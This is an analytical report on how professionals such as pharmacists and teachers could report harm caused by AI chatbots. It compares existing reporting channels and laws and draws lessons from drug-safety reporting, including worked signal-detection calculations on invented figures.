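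The closest thing to a test of nominated contacts may be a trial, reviewed in *A Further Look at Therapeutic Interventions for Suicide Attempts and Self-Harm*, in which adolescents leaving hospital nominated adults to support them. The adults received educational materials and checked in every week for three months. ChatGPT, by contrast, asks a contact to respond to a single message, with a web page for guidance. A single alert might not save lives even if weekly check-ins from a prepared adult do.

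False or careless alerts can do harm. Lurye describes a 13-year-old in Tennessee whose offensive joke to classmates triggered an alert from Gaggle. Police arrested her the same morning, and her mother says they strip-searched her and kept her in a cell overnight. Gaggle's chief executive said the school had not used the software as intended. State law required schools to report any threat of mass violence to the police, so the joke became a criminal matter when a teacher might have dealt with it by talking to her.

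An alert can also reveal something the young person had chosen not to share. In an Associated Press investigation that Newsday published, an advocate said that a student's family in Durham, North Carolina, learned the student was LGBTQ+ because of a Gaggle alert about self-harm. OpenAI's short messages reduce this risk by leaving out the conversation, though a worried parent may still ask what it was about.

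Critics also worry that alerts will drive users to services that don't send them. This is plausible, because many people raise a subject with a chatbot to avoid another person's reaction. Switching is also easy, since a teenager can register as an adult or use a phone instead of a school laptop. Users who switch would lose the alerts and perhaps also the first service's crisis-line messages and other safeguards.

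The objection is weakest for Trusted Contact, because adults who dislike the idea don't have to nominate anyone. Even so, ChatGPT warns users that it may notify someone just when they are being most candid, and some may stop typing. The objection is stronger for parental alerts and strongest in schools, where pupils have little say in the monitoring. Nobody seems to have measured how many users leave. OpenAI could check whether teenagers use ChatGPT less after a parent links an account, but researchers would have to ask the teenagers where they went instead.

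## Where a professional can report harm from a chatbot

A man who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, asks a chatbot which painkiller to use for a sore back. It recommends ibuprofen without asking what else he takes. The two drugs together make serious bleeding more likely, and a week later he is in hospital with a bleeding stomach. When he next collects his prescription, he tells his pharmacist what happened and shows her the conversation on his phone.

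This invented case is easier than most real ones would be, because the customer has told her about the chatbot, she recognises the problem immediately, and the exact wording is on the screen. She wants to tell someone who can stop the chatbot from giving the next customer the same advice. She could try four main places, but none suits her case well.

| | Developer's feedback button or support form | Yellow Card | AI Incident Database | Human Line Project |
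|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who may report | The user (button) or anyone (form) | Anyone, with the patient's permission | Anyone | Users and people who know them |
| What it asks for | A rating and comment, or a description | The product, the problem and any harm | Mainly a published account of the incident | Effects on the person's mental health and life |
| Who reads it | The company | The regulator's safety experts | The database's editors | The group and researchers it works with |
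| Does the developer receive it? | Yes | Possibly, if the product is a medical device | Only if it looks | Not automatically |
| Does the reporter hear back? | Rarely (button) or perhaps (form) | Gets a reference number, but no promise of a change | Can see whether the entry appears | Perhaps, as it is a support group |

### The developer

The feedback button is the quickest way to get the conversation to the developer. Feedback has to be sent from the user's account, so the man would have to press the button himself or hand the pharmacist his phone. The developer could then look up which model wrote the answer and when, which the man and the pharmacist may not know. It would learn about the hospital stay only if one of them typed that into the comment box. Without a comment, the developer could not distinguish the pharmacist's thumbs-down from one left by a user who found the answer too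 long.

A professional could write to the company's support staff and explain who she is and what happened. She would have to supply the conversation herself, perhaps as screenshots, because a company shouldn't open a customer's account at a stranger's request.

In both cases the report stays inside the company. The computer scientist Ehud Reiter, in *Real-world safety and harms from patient-facing LLMs*, writes that chatbot vendors treat users' feedback as sensitive commercial data. If 20 pharmacists reported the same bad answer, only the developer would know that all 20 had reported it. The developer might fix the answer within days, but outsiders couldn't tell if it did nothing.

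### Why a chatbot may not count as a medical device

The UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) runs the Yellow Card scheme, which has a reporting service for software and AI. Patients, carers and professionals can use it, according to MHRA's *How to report to the Yellow Card scheme*. But the service covers medical devices, which probably excludes general-purpose chatbots.

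Under UK law, software is a medical device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. MHRA's *Large Language Models and software as a medical device* (2023) concludes that a general-purpose model is unlikely to qualify if its developer makes no medical claims for it. A model adapted or advertised for medical use probably qualifies.

Whether software counts as a medical device can depend more on its maker's claims than on what it does. MHRA's *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026), guidance on tools that listen to a consultation and draft the notes, describes two products that summarise a conversation between a doctor and a patient in the same way. Only one counts as a medical device, because its maker advertises that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning and improves patient outcomes".

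Under the guidance, a disclaimer such as "not for diagnosis" doesn't help a company that makes or implies medical claims elsewhere. However, under the same guidance, misuse by users does not in itself give a product a new intended purpose, so millions of people asking a chatbot about their medicines would not be enough to make it a medical device.

Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI in June 2026, alleging that its promotion of ChatGPT leads ordinary consumers to believe the chatbot has clinical expertise. The case concerns American consumer law, but a UK regulator who reached the same view of the marketing might have grounds to treat ChatGPT as a medical device.

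For now, the way to report an injury could depend on which product the customer used. Yellow Card's guidance on software mentions symptom checkers and the harm that can result when their output leads someone not to seek medical advice. If the man had used an app that its maker sold for checking symptoms, the pharmacist could have reported the app.

She can still report the bleeding. The government's page *Report a problem with a medicine or medical device* (2014) lists side effects of medicines among the reasons to send a Yellow Card, and she could mention the chatbot in her description. I think this is worth doing, but the regulator would probably record one more case of a drug interaction it has known about for decades, and could easily fail to count the chatbot as the source of the advice.

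### What happened when the MHRA asked doctors to report AI errors

The UK has already asked professionals to report problems with AI, though in tools that doctors use themselves. In summer 2025 the MHRA urged GPs to report all suspected inaccuracies in their AI tools, including those that draft notes, according to *MHRA asks GPs to report all AI inaccuracies to Yellow Card scheme* in Pulse, a magazine for GPs. The regulator told Pulse that it had searched its database and found no reports about AI note-taking tools.

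The health service journal HSJ (2026) has since reported that Yellow Card received five reports about AI voice tools in the 12 months to the beginning of May. They concerned incorrectly captured information, files that failed to save, and patients' consent. If both searches covered the same kinds of product, all five reports arrived after the first search, so the appeal may have had a small effect.

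Experts told HSJ they would have expected more reports, given how widely GPs already use the tools. Suppose the tools drafted a million notes that year and one in a thousand contained an error that affected someone's care or nearly did. The five incidents doctors reported would then be 0.5% of the 1,000 that occurred.

The form was part of the problem. HSJ found that the Yellow Card website recognised only three of the 23 suppliers of voice tools registered with NHS England. The MHRA replied that people could use a separate form, and then added the other 20. Hugh Harvey, who runs a health technology consultancy, blamed low awareness of the scheme and the effort that reporting takes. Evidence gathered for a national commission on AI in healthcare, summarised by Patient Safety Learning (2026), also points to workload and to professionals not knowing that Yellow Card covers AI.

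Some doctors may also disagree about what is worth reporting. Dylan Summers, a GP, commented under Pulse's article that AI notes are presumably a first draft for the doctor to read over. Summers would not report a mistake they caught while rereading their own first draft, and asked why AI would be different.

The MHRA's definition of an adverse incident partly supports Summers. It covers events that "caused (or almost caused) an injury" or affected someone's treatment or diagnosis. A misspelt name that the doctor corrects doesn't meet that definition. But if the tool writes down ten times the right dose and the doctor happens to notice, that could count as almost causing an injury.

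When a doctor corrects an error in a draft written by software, the error can be useful evidence even though the patient was never in danger. Thousands of practices may use the same software and receive the same kind of error, and some of their doctors will miss it. A mistake in a doctor's own writing reveals little about what other doctors will write. A chatbot's bad advice can also be useful evidence when a pharmacist catches it before the customer follows it. The MHRA could get more of these reports by asking only for serious errors, since few GPs will fill in a form for every inaccuracy.

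The advice to doctors has also become harder to follow. In 2025 the MHRA told GPs to use only tools registered as medical devices, and NHS England said in its guidance that AI tools that summarise consultations would probably qualify. In July 2026 the MHRA issued guidance stating that tools that only transcribe or summarise for a doctor to review are not medical devices. The Royal College of Physicians objected that this would weaken oversight and make individual clinicians more responsible for errors. GPs could reasonably be unsure whether the 2025 advice still covers the tools they use.

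The national commission published its recommendations in September 2026. They include improving Yellow Card and defining a medical device more clearly, according to HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) adds that the public should be able to search for adverse incidents involving a particular AI device. The government has promised a formal response.

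England's health safety investigator, HSSIB, is also examining the voice tools. Its *The use of Ambient Voice Technology in hospitals* reports signs that the routes for reporting AI incidents are not mature enough to give confidence that anyone is spotting new risks. The investigation's findings are due in summer 2027. MHRA's *Patient safety essay competition* (2026) asks medical and pharmacy students for practical ways to improve reporting of AI-related harms.

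The five reports are discouraging for the wider proposal. The doctors used the AI themselves, could see its mistakes on their own screens and had a regulator asking for reports. A pharmacist who hears about a customer's chatbot has none of these advantages. But she may be more motivated to report, because her customer ended up in hospital, while most errors in draft notes harm nobody.

### Incident databases and support groups

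The AI Incident Database is a public collection of harms and near-harms involving AI. Anyone can submit an incident, and submissions wait in a queue for an editor. Entries rely largely on published accounts, so a pharmacist who has only a private conversation to report has little to link to. Reiter says most people have never heard of the database.

Professionals' observations do enter the database, but often because a journalist wrote about them. For example, report 6848 reproduces a WKAR story that includes Emilia Marcyk's account of readers asking for references that don't exist. The story describes the problem well for a general audience, but it doesn't identify which chatbot invented any particular reference, what the reader had asked, or when. A developer reading the entry would learn that librarians have a problem with chatbots in general, but not whether its own product was responsible.

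News coverage can also make a finding sound more certain than it was. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that uses AI to find incidents in news articles. Its entry on the Danish study of psychiatric notes, *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients*, includes an AI-generated explanation stating that chatbot use "has directly led to worsening mental health conditions and even suicides". The study found potentially harmful consequences in 38 patients but could not show that chatbots caused them.

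The monitor also listed those 38 patients as a single incident. Psychiatric staff had recorded each case separately, with details that might have shown whether several patients had trouble with the same product. The cases reached the monitor through a research paper, news articles and an AI summary, and by then nobody could compare them.

Regulators and journalists can still use the databases to see what kinds of harm have occurred, and the bromide poisoning became widely known because three clinicians published it. But journalists and medical editors prefer unusual cases. A stomach bleed from taking warfarin with ibuprofen is a well-known risk, so a case would probably interest neither, even though far more people take those drugs than eat sodium bromide.

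The Human Line Project accepts accounts of mental health harm directly and does not require a news story. It would suit a psychiatric nurse or a teacher better than this pharmacist. The form used to collect the 185 accounts mentioned earlier had no question about what the chatbot had written, which limits how much a developer could do with the answers. The project's strength is that people use it. It gathered 37 times as many accounts as Yellow Card received about AI voice tools in a year, although the two counts cover different periods and products.

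### What the law requires

Laws on AI incidents mostly oblige companies to report. Few give an outside professional anywhere to send a case.

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. These include serious harm to a person's health that an AI system caused directly or indirectly, so the stomach bleed could qualify. The Commission gained the power to fine developers in August 2026.

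A developer can report only the harm it knows about. A pharmacist in Dublin could therefore help by writing to the company and stating plainly that its chatbot's answer put a man in hospital. The company would then have to decide whether to tell the AI Office, but the pharmacist would have no obvious way to find out what it decided.

The Act separately requires providers of high-risk systems, which include many AI medical devices, to report a serious incident within 15 days of learning about it, or within ten if someone has died. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most high-risk rules, but in November 2025 the Commission proposed delaying the main requirements until December 2027 for some systems and August 2028 for others. These dates matter little to the pharmacist, because a general-purpose chatbot that isn't a medical device would not normally count as high-risk.

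The Act does give outsiders one route. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) notes that the Act includes a right to complain to a market surveillance authority, a national body that enforces the rules. The complaint has to concern an infringement of the Act, and bad advice about a painkiller is not necessarily one. The pharmacist also knows too little about how the company works to show that it broke a rule.

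Sixteen US states passed chatbot laws from January through July 2026, according to *AI Chatbots* (2026), a study by JCOTS, the Virginia legislature's technology commission. These laws typically require a chatbot to disclose that it isn't human and to refer suicidal users to a helpline. Many also require the operator to report safety figures and adverse incidents each year. The state's attorney general usually enforces them. A professional can write to the attorney general, as any resident can, but the typical law does not set up a channel for reporting individual cases. JCOTS also warns that attorney general offices are often short of staff and money.

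Since January 2026, California's law on frontier AI, SB 53, has required developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, generally within 15 days. The office must also give the public a way to report them. The pharmacist could use it in principle, but her case is far too small to qualify. The law covers events such as an injury caused by a loss of control over a model, or a catastrophe that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people.

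New York's equivalent, the RAISE Act, takes effect in January 2027 and will give developers 72 hours to report. It also focuses on extreme risks, so it is unlikely to help with one customer's stomach bleed.

Congress had passed no chatbot law by August 2026. In *Millions use chatbots for mental health. Accountability can’t wait*, Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, asks Congress to make developers monitor their products and report serious incidents, but does not ask for a way for doctors to report them.

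Virginia's Joint Commission on Technology and Science (JCOTS) lists some options that would come closer to giving professionals a way to report harm. Chatbot operators would have to give users a clear way to report harmful conversations and send the state an annual report on the complaints. The state's behavioural health department would also collect data from local mental health services on crises associated with digital products, which would use what professionals see without requiring each of them to find the right form.

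### The case for a public reporting system

Bommasani and colleagues make the most developed argument for a government reporting system. California's governor asked for their study in 2024, after vetoing an AI safety bill, and their working group of academics published it in June 2025.

Advocates of incident reporting argue that no safety policy can prevent every harm, so governments need to learn what happens after a system is released. Reports can reveal harms that nobody thought to test for, prompt companies to fix problems early, and help officials and developers coordinate. Advocates expect a reporting system to cost less than many other kinds of regulation, because companies bear a cost only when something goes wrong.

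Bommasani and colleagues recommend that developers be required to report and that users be able to. They note that in other industries, practitioners may be among those required or allowed to report. The agency that runs the system would pass each report to whichever regulator has the relevant expertise. A pharmacist could then send one report without first working out whether a chatbot is a medical device, which is an important advantage over current arrangements. Bommasani and colleagues also want to combine reporting schemes where possible, so that people don't tire of filling in several forms.

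They acknowledge that the agency must define which events count, pay people to investigate them, and overcome under-reporting, which persists even where the law requires reports, as with reactions to vaccines. Reviewing reports can be expensive. They cite an estimate that the US cybersecurity agency will spend billions of dollars over ten years on mandatory reports of cyber incidents. To encourage reporting, they suggest confidentiality and some protection from punishment. One model is American aviation, where pilots and others can report safety problems in confidence to NASA instead of to the regulator that could penalise them.

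Two of their aims seem to conflict. They want the system to catch unexpected harms, but they also recommend starting with a narrow definition, because broad ones have sometimes brought in so many trivial reports that useful ones were hard to find. The agency could do both by defining the outcome narrowly and accepting any cause. For example, it could ask for any case in which someone needed hospital treatment after following an AI system's advice. The pharmacist could apply that test in seconds, even to a danger that nobody had foreseen, but it would exclude the mistakes she catches in time.

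They propose that a developer could earn an exemption from mandatory reporting by testing its model thoroughly before release and publishing a summary. This seems mistaken for consumer chatbots, because a company that tests well should still have to report the harms its tests did not predict.

SB 53 became law three months after the study. It adopted mandatory reporting by developers and voluntary reporting by the public, but only for the most extreme incidents. Ordinary harms, the kind pharmacists and teachers see, still have no equivalent reporting system.

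### What a useful report contains

The pharmacist's report might look like this.

| Field | Example | Why it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Product | Name of the chatbot, phone app, free account | Identifies the company and the version of the service |
| Model version | As shown in the app, or "not known" | Shows whether the faulty model is still in use |
| Date and time | 3 November, about 9 p.m. | Lets the developer work out the model if the user can't |
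| Transcript | Whole conversation, attached with his consent | Shows what he asked and what the chatbot failed to ask |
| What the user did | Took ibuprofen daily for a week | Confirms that he followed the advice |
| Outcome | Stomach bleed, two nights in hospital, recovered | Shows how serious the harm was |
| Other possible causes | Recent increase in warfarin dose | Helps with causality assessment |
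| Repeat test | Same question two days later, same answer | Suggests that other users may get the answer too |
| Reporter's role | Community pharmacist, saw the transcript, did not treat him | Shows what the reporter knows at first hand |

The transcript is the most valuable field in this case because the chatbot's error was an omission, which a summary such as "the chatbot recommended ibuprofen" would not show.

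Even the whole conversation may not be enough, because some chatbots keep information from earlier ones. The pharmacist should therefore ask whether the patient had ever told the chatbot about the warfarin. If he had, the chatbot failed to use information it already had, which is a different fault from failing to ask and may need a different fix. If he removes private details from the transcript before she sends it, the report should mark each cut so that the developer knows the transcript is incomplete.

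Many professionals will have much less information than this. The clinicians in the bromide case never saw their patient's conversation, and a teacher may know only that a pupil talks to "an AI" at night. A form that rejects incomplete reports would lose these cases, so most fields should accept "not known". The essential fields are probably the product, the approximate date, what happened to the person and how the reporter knows. The form should also ask for permission to contact the reporter again, because the user may still have the conversation on their phone.

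## What drug-safety reporting shows about professionals' reports

If the pharmacist suspected that a medicine, rather than a chatbot, had caused harm, she would know where to report it. Drug regulators have collected professionals' reports of suspected harm for more than sixty years, and researchers have studied how many harms go unreported, why, and what persuades people to report more. Regulators also have methods for finding patterns in reports that are incomplete and sometimes wrong.

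### From thalidomide to the Yellow Card

According to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Why pharmacy students should know about the Yellow Card scheme*, doctors gave thalidomide to pregnant women for morning sickness in the late 1950s, and it caused serious birth defects in thousands of babies. *An historical overview over Pharmacovigilance* reports that the Australian doctor McBride wrote to the Lancet in 1961 that malformations rose from 1.5% of babies to as many as 20% when the mother had taken the drug. The same year, a German doctor, Lenz, raised the same suspicion at a paediatric conference. Neither had a reporting scheme to write to, so their warnings reached other doctors through a journal and a newspaper.

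The increase McBride described was about thirteenfold, large enough for one doctor to notice. Psychosis, self-harm and bleeding ulcers all occur without chatbots, and a single teacher or pharmacist is unlikely to see an increase that large. Someone would need to combine their cases with those of others.

The UK set up the Yellow Card scheme for this purpose in 1964, and Sir Derrick Dunlop wrote to doctors and dentists to explain it. Forty years later, the *Report of an Independent Review of Access to the Yellow Card Scheme* recommended keeping its basic principles. Reporting is voluntary and confidential, and a professional needs only a suspicion to make a report.

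### One report through the system

Suppose a customer tells a pharmacist that, two nights after starting a new sleeping pill, he saw spiders that weren't there. She needs only four pieces of information to report this: a patient, a reporter, a suspected product and a suspected reaction. She doesn't have to name the patient, since an age or sex is enough to show that he exists. The dose, the dates and his other medicines would make the report more useful, but they aren't required.

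Someone then translates her description into standard terms, so "spiders on the ceiling" becomes a visual hallucination. *Factors associated with the completeness of information provided* (Dubrall, Christ and colleagues, 2025) describes MedDRA, the dictionary that European regulators use. It has five levels, and the broadest is the part of the body affected. An analyst can therefore count visual hallucinations alone or all psychiatric reactions together.

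Next, the report is added to a database with many others. Cave reports in *The value of submitting a Yellow Card report cannot be overstated* that the Yellow Card scheme receives about 60,000 reports in an average year. EudraVigilance combines reports from across the European Economic Area, and the World Health Organization runs a global database. A pharmacist might see one such hallucination in her career, while databases this large could hold dozens of cases.

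Assessors can then ask whether the pill probably caused this man's hallucinations, and whether similar cases in other people form a pattern. Often they can't tell whether the drug caused an individual case. Dubrall and colleagues used a random sample of 479 German reports that assessors had judged individually. The assessors considered the drug at least a possible cause in 274 reports and an unlikely cause in one, but couldn't assess the other 204 (43%). Reports that can't be assessed individually can still help show a pattern.

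If the pattern holds up, the UK regulator can change the product information, restrict what the drug is used for, make an over-the-counter medicine prescription-only or publish a warning, according to *Pharmacovigilance in High-Income Countries*.

The pharmacist has to do only the first of these steps, and she doesn't need to know whether anyone else has seen the same thing. But the four places where she could report a chatbot don't routinely pool their cases, so if pharmacists reported the same problem to different places, each could look like the only person with the complaint.

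### Pharmacists and patients as reporters

The scheme relied on doctors and dentists at first. It began accepting reports from pharmacists in 1997, from nurses, midwives and health visitors in 2002, and from patients nationwide in 2005, according to Avery, Anderson and colleagues (2011), in *Evaluation of patient reporting of adverse drug reactions*.

As early as 1983, after the withdrawal of the drug benoxaprofen, a UK working party considered patient reports but decided against them. It advised patients to tell their doctors instead, in the hope that the doctors would report. The UK later abandoned this arrangement, partly because doctors reported so few of the reactions they could have. A chatbot scheme that relied on professionals alone would also depend on users telling a professional and the professional filing a report.

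Avery and colleagues compared 5,180 reports from patients with 20,949 from professionals, all sent in the two years from October 2005. About the same proportion of each group's reports were serious. The patients described their reactions in more detail and more often explained the effect on their lives. Adding their reports to the professionals' revealed 47 serious reactions that the drugs' official product information did not yet mention. A few signals in the professionals' reports disappeared when the researchers combined the two sets, but a larger number of new signals appeared.

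Patients sent about 7% of Yellow Card reports in 2014, according to MHRA's *Yellow Card Scheme looks to the future at 50th anniversary forum*, but MHRA now describes the public as its largest group of contributors. In the German data for 2018 to 2021, consumers sent 121,144 reports, more than physicians and pharmacists combined. Pharmacists and their staff sent 22% of Yellow Cards in 2018, which The Pharmaceutical Journal considered low for the experts in medicines.

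Professionals' reports aren't reliably more complete either. Dubrall and colleagues used a score that starts at 1 and shrinks with each missing item. Leaving out the patient's sex, for example, multiplies the score by 0.7, which puts an otherwise complete report below 0.8, the threshold for being well documented. In their earlier work on the same reports, consumers' reports scored about as well as those from physicians and pharmacists. *The completeness of adverse drug reaction reports in South Africa* likewise found no practically important difference. In South Korea, hospitals and clinics sent more complete reports than pharmacies did, according to *Differential completeness of spontaneous adverse event reports*.

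The score measures only whether a field is filled in, not whether the entry is correct. Even so, it showed that reports about children and older people were less complete than reports about middle-aged people. This gap would matter for chatbots because many vulnerable users are children or older people.

The drug evidence gives little reason to make professionals the only route for reports about chatbots. Professionals would add most when the person harmed can't or won't report, for example because they are a child or don't recognise their own delusion.

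### How many reactions go unreported

The standard estimate of how many drug reactions go unreported comes from *Under-reporting of adverse drug reactions* (Hazell and Shakir, 2006), a review of 37 studies from 12 countries. Each study looked intensively for drug reactions in a group of patients, then checked how many had reached the reporting scheme. In the median study, 94% of the reactions had not reached the scheme, and the middle half of the studies ranged from 82% to 98%.

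In general practice, the median share of reactions that went unreported was 95% overall and 80% for serious reactions. In hospitals, it stayed at 95% even for the more serious ones. When researchers looked for a specific serious reaction to a specific drug, 85% still went unreported.

Later estimates are similar. *Awareness and compliance with pharmacovigilance requirements amongst UK oncology healthcare professionals* puts reporting in the UK at 10% of serious reactions and 2% to 4% of the rest. But rates can differ widely between places, and some hospitals evidently can report most of their serious cases. *Adverse drug reaction management in hospital settings* cites a Canadian study of toxic epidermal necrolysis, a life-threatening reaction in which the skin peels away. Only 4% of 674 episodes reached the national programme. At a single Australian centre, 71.6% of 81 patients with severe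 skin reactions had a report.

Pharmacists often see adverse drug reactions they don't report. *Reporting, Monitoring, and Handling of Adverse Drug Reactions in Australia* describes a 2017 survey in which 205 community pharmacists had seen a reaction in a patient, but only 82 had reported one to the regulator in the previous year.

Other professionals may not realise that they have seen a reaction, and those most confident that they would report one may notice the fewest. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions in Finland*, 55 of the professionals surveyed had never sent a report, and 78% of those said they would have done so if they had noticed a reaction. Among the 77 who had reported at least once, only 51% said they always did.

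### The reasons professionals give

In 1976 the researcher Inman listed the reasons doctors fail to report adverse drug reactions and called them the "seven deadly sins". *Factors Associated with Underreporting of Adverse Drug Reactions by Health Care Professionals* (García-Abeijon, Costa and colleagues, 2023) sorts the findings of 65 studies using an expanded version of the list.

| Reason | Studies that found it | Average share of respondents who gave it |
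|---|---|---|
| Not knowing what to report, or how | 86.2% | 37.8% |
| No time or interest, or putting it off | 84.6% | 33.3% |
| Believing that drugs on the market are safe | 46.2% | 28.6% |
| Fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion | 44.6% | 26.9% |
| Believing that the cause is nearly impossible to establish | 33.8% | 34.4% |
| No form to hand | 33.8% | 37.4% |
| No feedback on earlier reports | 9.2% | 29.4% |

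The middle column shows the percentage of studies, not of people, so it doesn't mean that 86% of professionals are ignorant of the rules. In the UK, an estimated 85% of health professionals knew of the reporting scheme in 2014, so lack of awareness is rarely the problem there. More of them may be unsure whether a particular reaction is worth reporting. The answers also come from people willing to fill in a survey, and none of the 65 studies described those who weren't.

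Two of these reasons for not reporting would probably be stronger with chatbots. Doubt about the cause stops many professionals from reporting a drug, and a chatbot's part in a psychiatric illness is usually harder to judge. Professionals also do not yet have an obvious form to fill in. Complacency may be less of a problem, because few teachers or clinicians assume that someone has tested a chatbot as thoroughly as a medicine.

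### Attempts to raise reporting

Training makes professionals more likely to report, at least for a while. *Educational interventions in pharmacovigilance* (Cervantes-Arellano, Castelán-Martínez and colleagues, 2024) combined five randomised trials and found that education multiplied the odds of a report by 4.74 (95% interval 2.46 to 9.12). Workshops multiplied the odds by 6.26. Telephone calls appeared to help less, and their interval (0.77 to 8.73) includes no effect.

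The effect of the workshops shrank quickly. The odds ratio was 17.0 after four months, 4.0 after eight, 3.5 after twelve and 3.1 after sixteen. All three workshop trials took place in Portugal, so results might differ elsewhere, but the decline seems to be general. *Increasing adverse drug reaction reporting* describes a programme of posters, lectures, online teaching and reminders at an Israeli medical centre. The odds of a report were 74 times those in the comparison group during the programme, then fell. *The Role of an Interventional Program for Improving Pharmacovigilance* describes a children's hospital where reporting returned to its original level within a year.

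Cheaper reminders have done little to increase reporting. Swedish researchers sent health centres three letters over nine months and saw no clear effect. When they tried e-mails instead, the centres that got them submitted 56 reports, compared with 55 from the centres that didn't.

Small rewards may increase reporting. One Swedish county offered doctors two lottery tickets for each report, and over six months reports rose 59% on the year before, while a comparison county saw no change. But the two counties produced only 57 and 49 reports. With only one county in each group, something else could also explain the difference. Of the doctors who answered a questionnaire, 80% did not believe a small bonus would be useful.

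The 2004 review of the Yellow Card scheme opposed both paying for reports and making them compulsory, noting that legal duties to report had not raised reporting rates in other countries. It preferred feedback, and reporting rates were higher where regional centres replied to the people who reported. In the survey by Avery and colleagues, 60.8% of patients who had sent a Yellow Card would have liked feedback on it, and about half as many expected it.

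A single national appeal to teachers and pharmacists about chatbots would therefore probably produce a short burst of reports. It might be better to recruit a few hundred schools, pharmacies and clinics, train their staff every few months and tell them what became of each report. Such a network would miss most harms, but its organisers, unlike those of a national scheme, would know how many people its members see.

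### Finding a signal in invented chatbot reports

Suppose a scheme for chatbots has received 500 reports, 100 about a chatbot called model X and 400 about all other models. Delusions are the subject of 20 of the reports about model X and 30 of the others.

| | Delusions | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model X | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Other models | 30 | 370 | 400 |

If delusions made up the same share of reports on model X as on the others, there would be seven or eight of them, not 20. The proportional reporting ratio (PRR) divides one share by the other:

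PRR = (20 / 100) / (30 / 400) = 0.20 / 0.075 ≈ 2.67

Delusions are thus 2.67 times as large a share of the reports on model X. The reporting odds ratio (ROR) makes a similar comparison with odds, setting delusions against all the other harms instead of against the total:

ROR = (20 / 80) / (30 / 370) ≈ 3.08

With counts this small, chance could account for some of the difference. Analysts estimate how much by taking the natural logarithm of the ROR, whose standard error depends on all four counts:

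standard error = √(1/20 + 1/80 + 1/30 + 1/370) ≈ 0.314

They add and subtract 1.96 standard errors and convert the results back to ratios, which gives a 95% interval of about 1.67 to 5.70. The whole interval is above 1, so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. Model X would also meet a common rule of thumb in drug safety, which requires at least three cases, a PRR of at least 2 and a statistical test result that is unlikely to be due to chance.

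Some pairs of a model and a harm will pass by chance. If analysts checked 1,000 pairs and no model was really worse than the rest, around 25 would still have an interval entirely above 1.

Neither ratio measures a user's risk, because the calculation doesn't include the number of users. Suppose model X has 100 million users and the other models also have 100 million between them. Model X then has 0.2 reports of delusions per million users and the others have 0.3, so delusion reports are rarer among its users. Its PRR is high because it gets so few complaints about anything else.

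Improving model X could even make its ratio look worse. If its developer fixed other faults and the 80 other reports fell to 30, delusions would account for 20 of 50 reports, and the PRR would double to 5.33 with no increase in reports of delusions. Shares can also explain why signals disappeared when Avery and colleagues combined patients' reports with professionals', because new reports about other reactions reduce the original reaction's share of the total.

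Under-reporting doesn't change either ratio if it reduces all four counts by the same proportion. If only a tenth of these reports had arrived, the counts would be 2, 8, 3 and 37, but the interval for the ROR would stretch from about 0.44 to 21.6, and nobody could tell the pattern from chance. The signal would therefore be delayed until more reports came in. If the losses are uneven, they can create a false signal or hide a real one.

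### What publicity does to the reports

News coverage is a common cause of uneven reporting. After a warning about a drug, doctors look for the reaction it describes, patients remember symptoms from months earlier, and reports rise even if the drug is harming no more people than before.

Suppose a newspaper reports that model X reinforces delusions, and professionals become twice as likely to report delusions in its users. Delusion reports rise from 20 out of 100 to 40 out of 120, and the PRR rises from 2.67 to 4.44. A different story could hide the same signal. If coverage of a suicide brought in 100 extra reports about model X and suicide, delusions would account for 20 of 200 reports, and the PRR would fall to 1.33.

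News about chatbot harms is heavily weighted towards the worst outcomes. *Mass Media Narratives of Psychiatric Adverse Events Associated With Generative AI Chatbots* (Chung, Bernier and Hudon, 2026) covers 71 articles, published between September 2025 and January 2026, about psychiatric harm that followed chatbot use. Of the articles with enough detail to code the outcome, 57.4% concerned a suicide. ChatGPT featured in 71.8% of all the articles, which may partly reflect how many people use it. The study did not examine whether the coverage led anyone to send a report, but a professional who learned about chatbot harms from these articles might watch for suicidal teenagers who use ChatGPT and overlook an adult who uses a lesser-known companion app.

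The 71 articles described only 36 separate cases, and a reporting scheme can also count the same person more than once. A teacher, a parent and a psychiatrist might each report the same teenager. Staff would need the age, date and product to recognise the duplicates.

Publicity can also make a count more accurate. The extra 20 reports of delusions could all be genuine cases that professionals had previously missed. In that case, 40 is closer to the truth than 20, but the publicity has made comparisons with other models unfair. A form could help analysts by recording the date of the harm as well as the date the report arrived. If most of the new reports describe events from before the news story, publicity probably explains the surge.

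### How many harmed users it takes

The losses from disclosure to report can now be put together, though only as an illustration. Start with 1,000 people harmed by a chatbot. Suppose 16.4% tell a trusted adult, the share of young users in the RAND survey who had told one about their chatbot use. Suppose too that the adult recognises the chatbot's part in half of those cases, which is a guess, and that 6% of the recognised cases lead to a report, as in Hazell and Shakir's median study. Then

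1,000 × 0.164 × 0.5 × 0.06 ≈ 5 reports.

At that rate, a scheme could expect three reports for about every 610 people harmed. Other assumptions give very different answers.

| Assumption | Reports per 1,000 harmed users | Harmed users per three expected reports |
|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 4.9 | 610 |
| Twice as many tell someone | 9.8 | 305 |
| Reporting triples to 18% | 14.8 | 203 |
| Both improvements | 29.5 | 102 |
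| One in ten recognised, 2% reported | 0.3 | 9,100 |

None of the inputs was measured on people harmed by a chatbot, and the 16.4% may include some who told only a parent. The 6% may be too low, because it is a share of all the reactions researchers could find, including those no doctor had recognised. The estimate also deducts unrecognised cases separately, so it counts some failures twice. Without that deduction, the estimate doubles to 9.8 reports per 1,000.

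Doubling the rate at any one step doubles the number of reports. The best evidence is for improving the last step, where workshops still roughly tripled the odds of a drug report a year later. Asking about chatbots might double disclosure, but nobody has shown that it does.

The actual number of reports may also differ from the expected three; it could be one or five. If reports arrive independently, 610 harmed users would give a 58% chance of at least three reports. A 95% chance would require about 1,280 harmed users.

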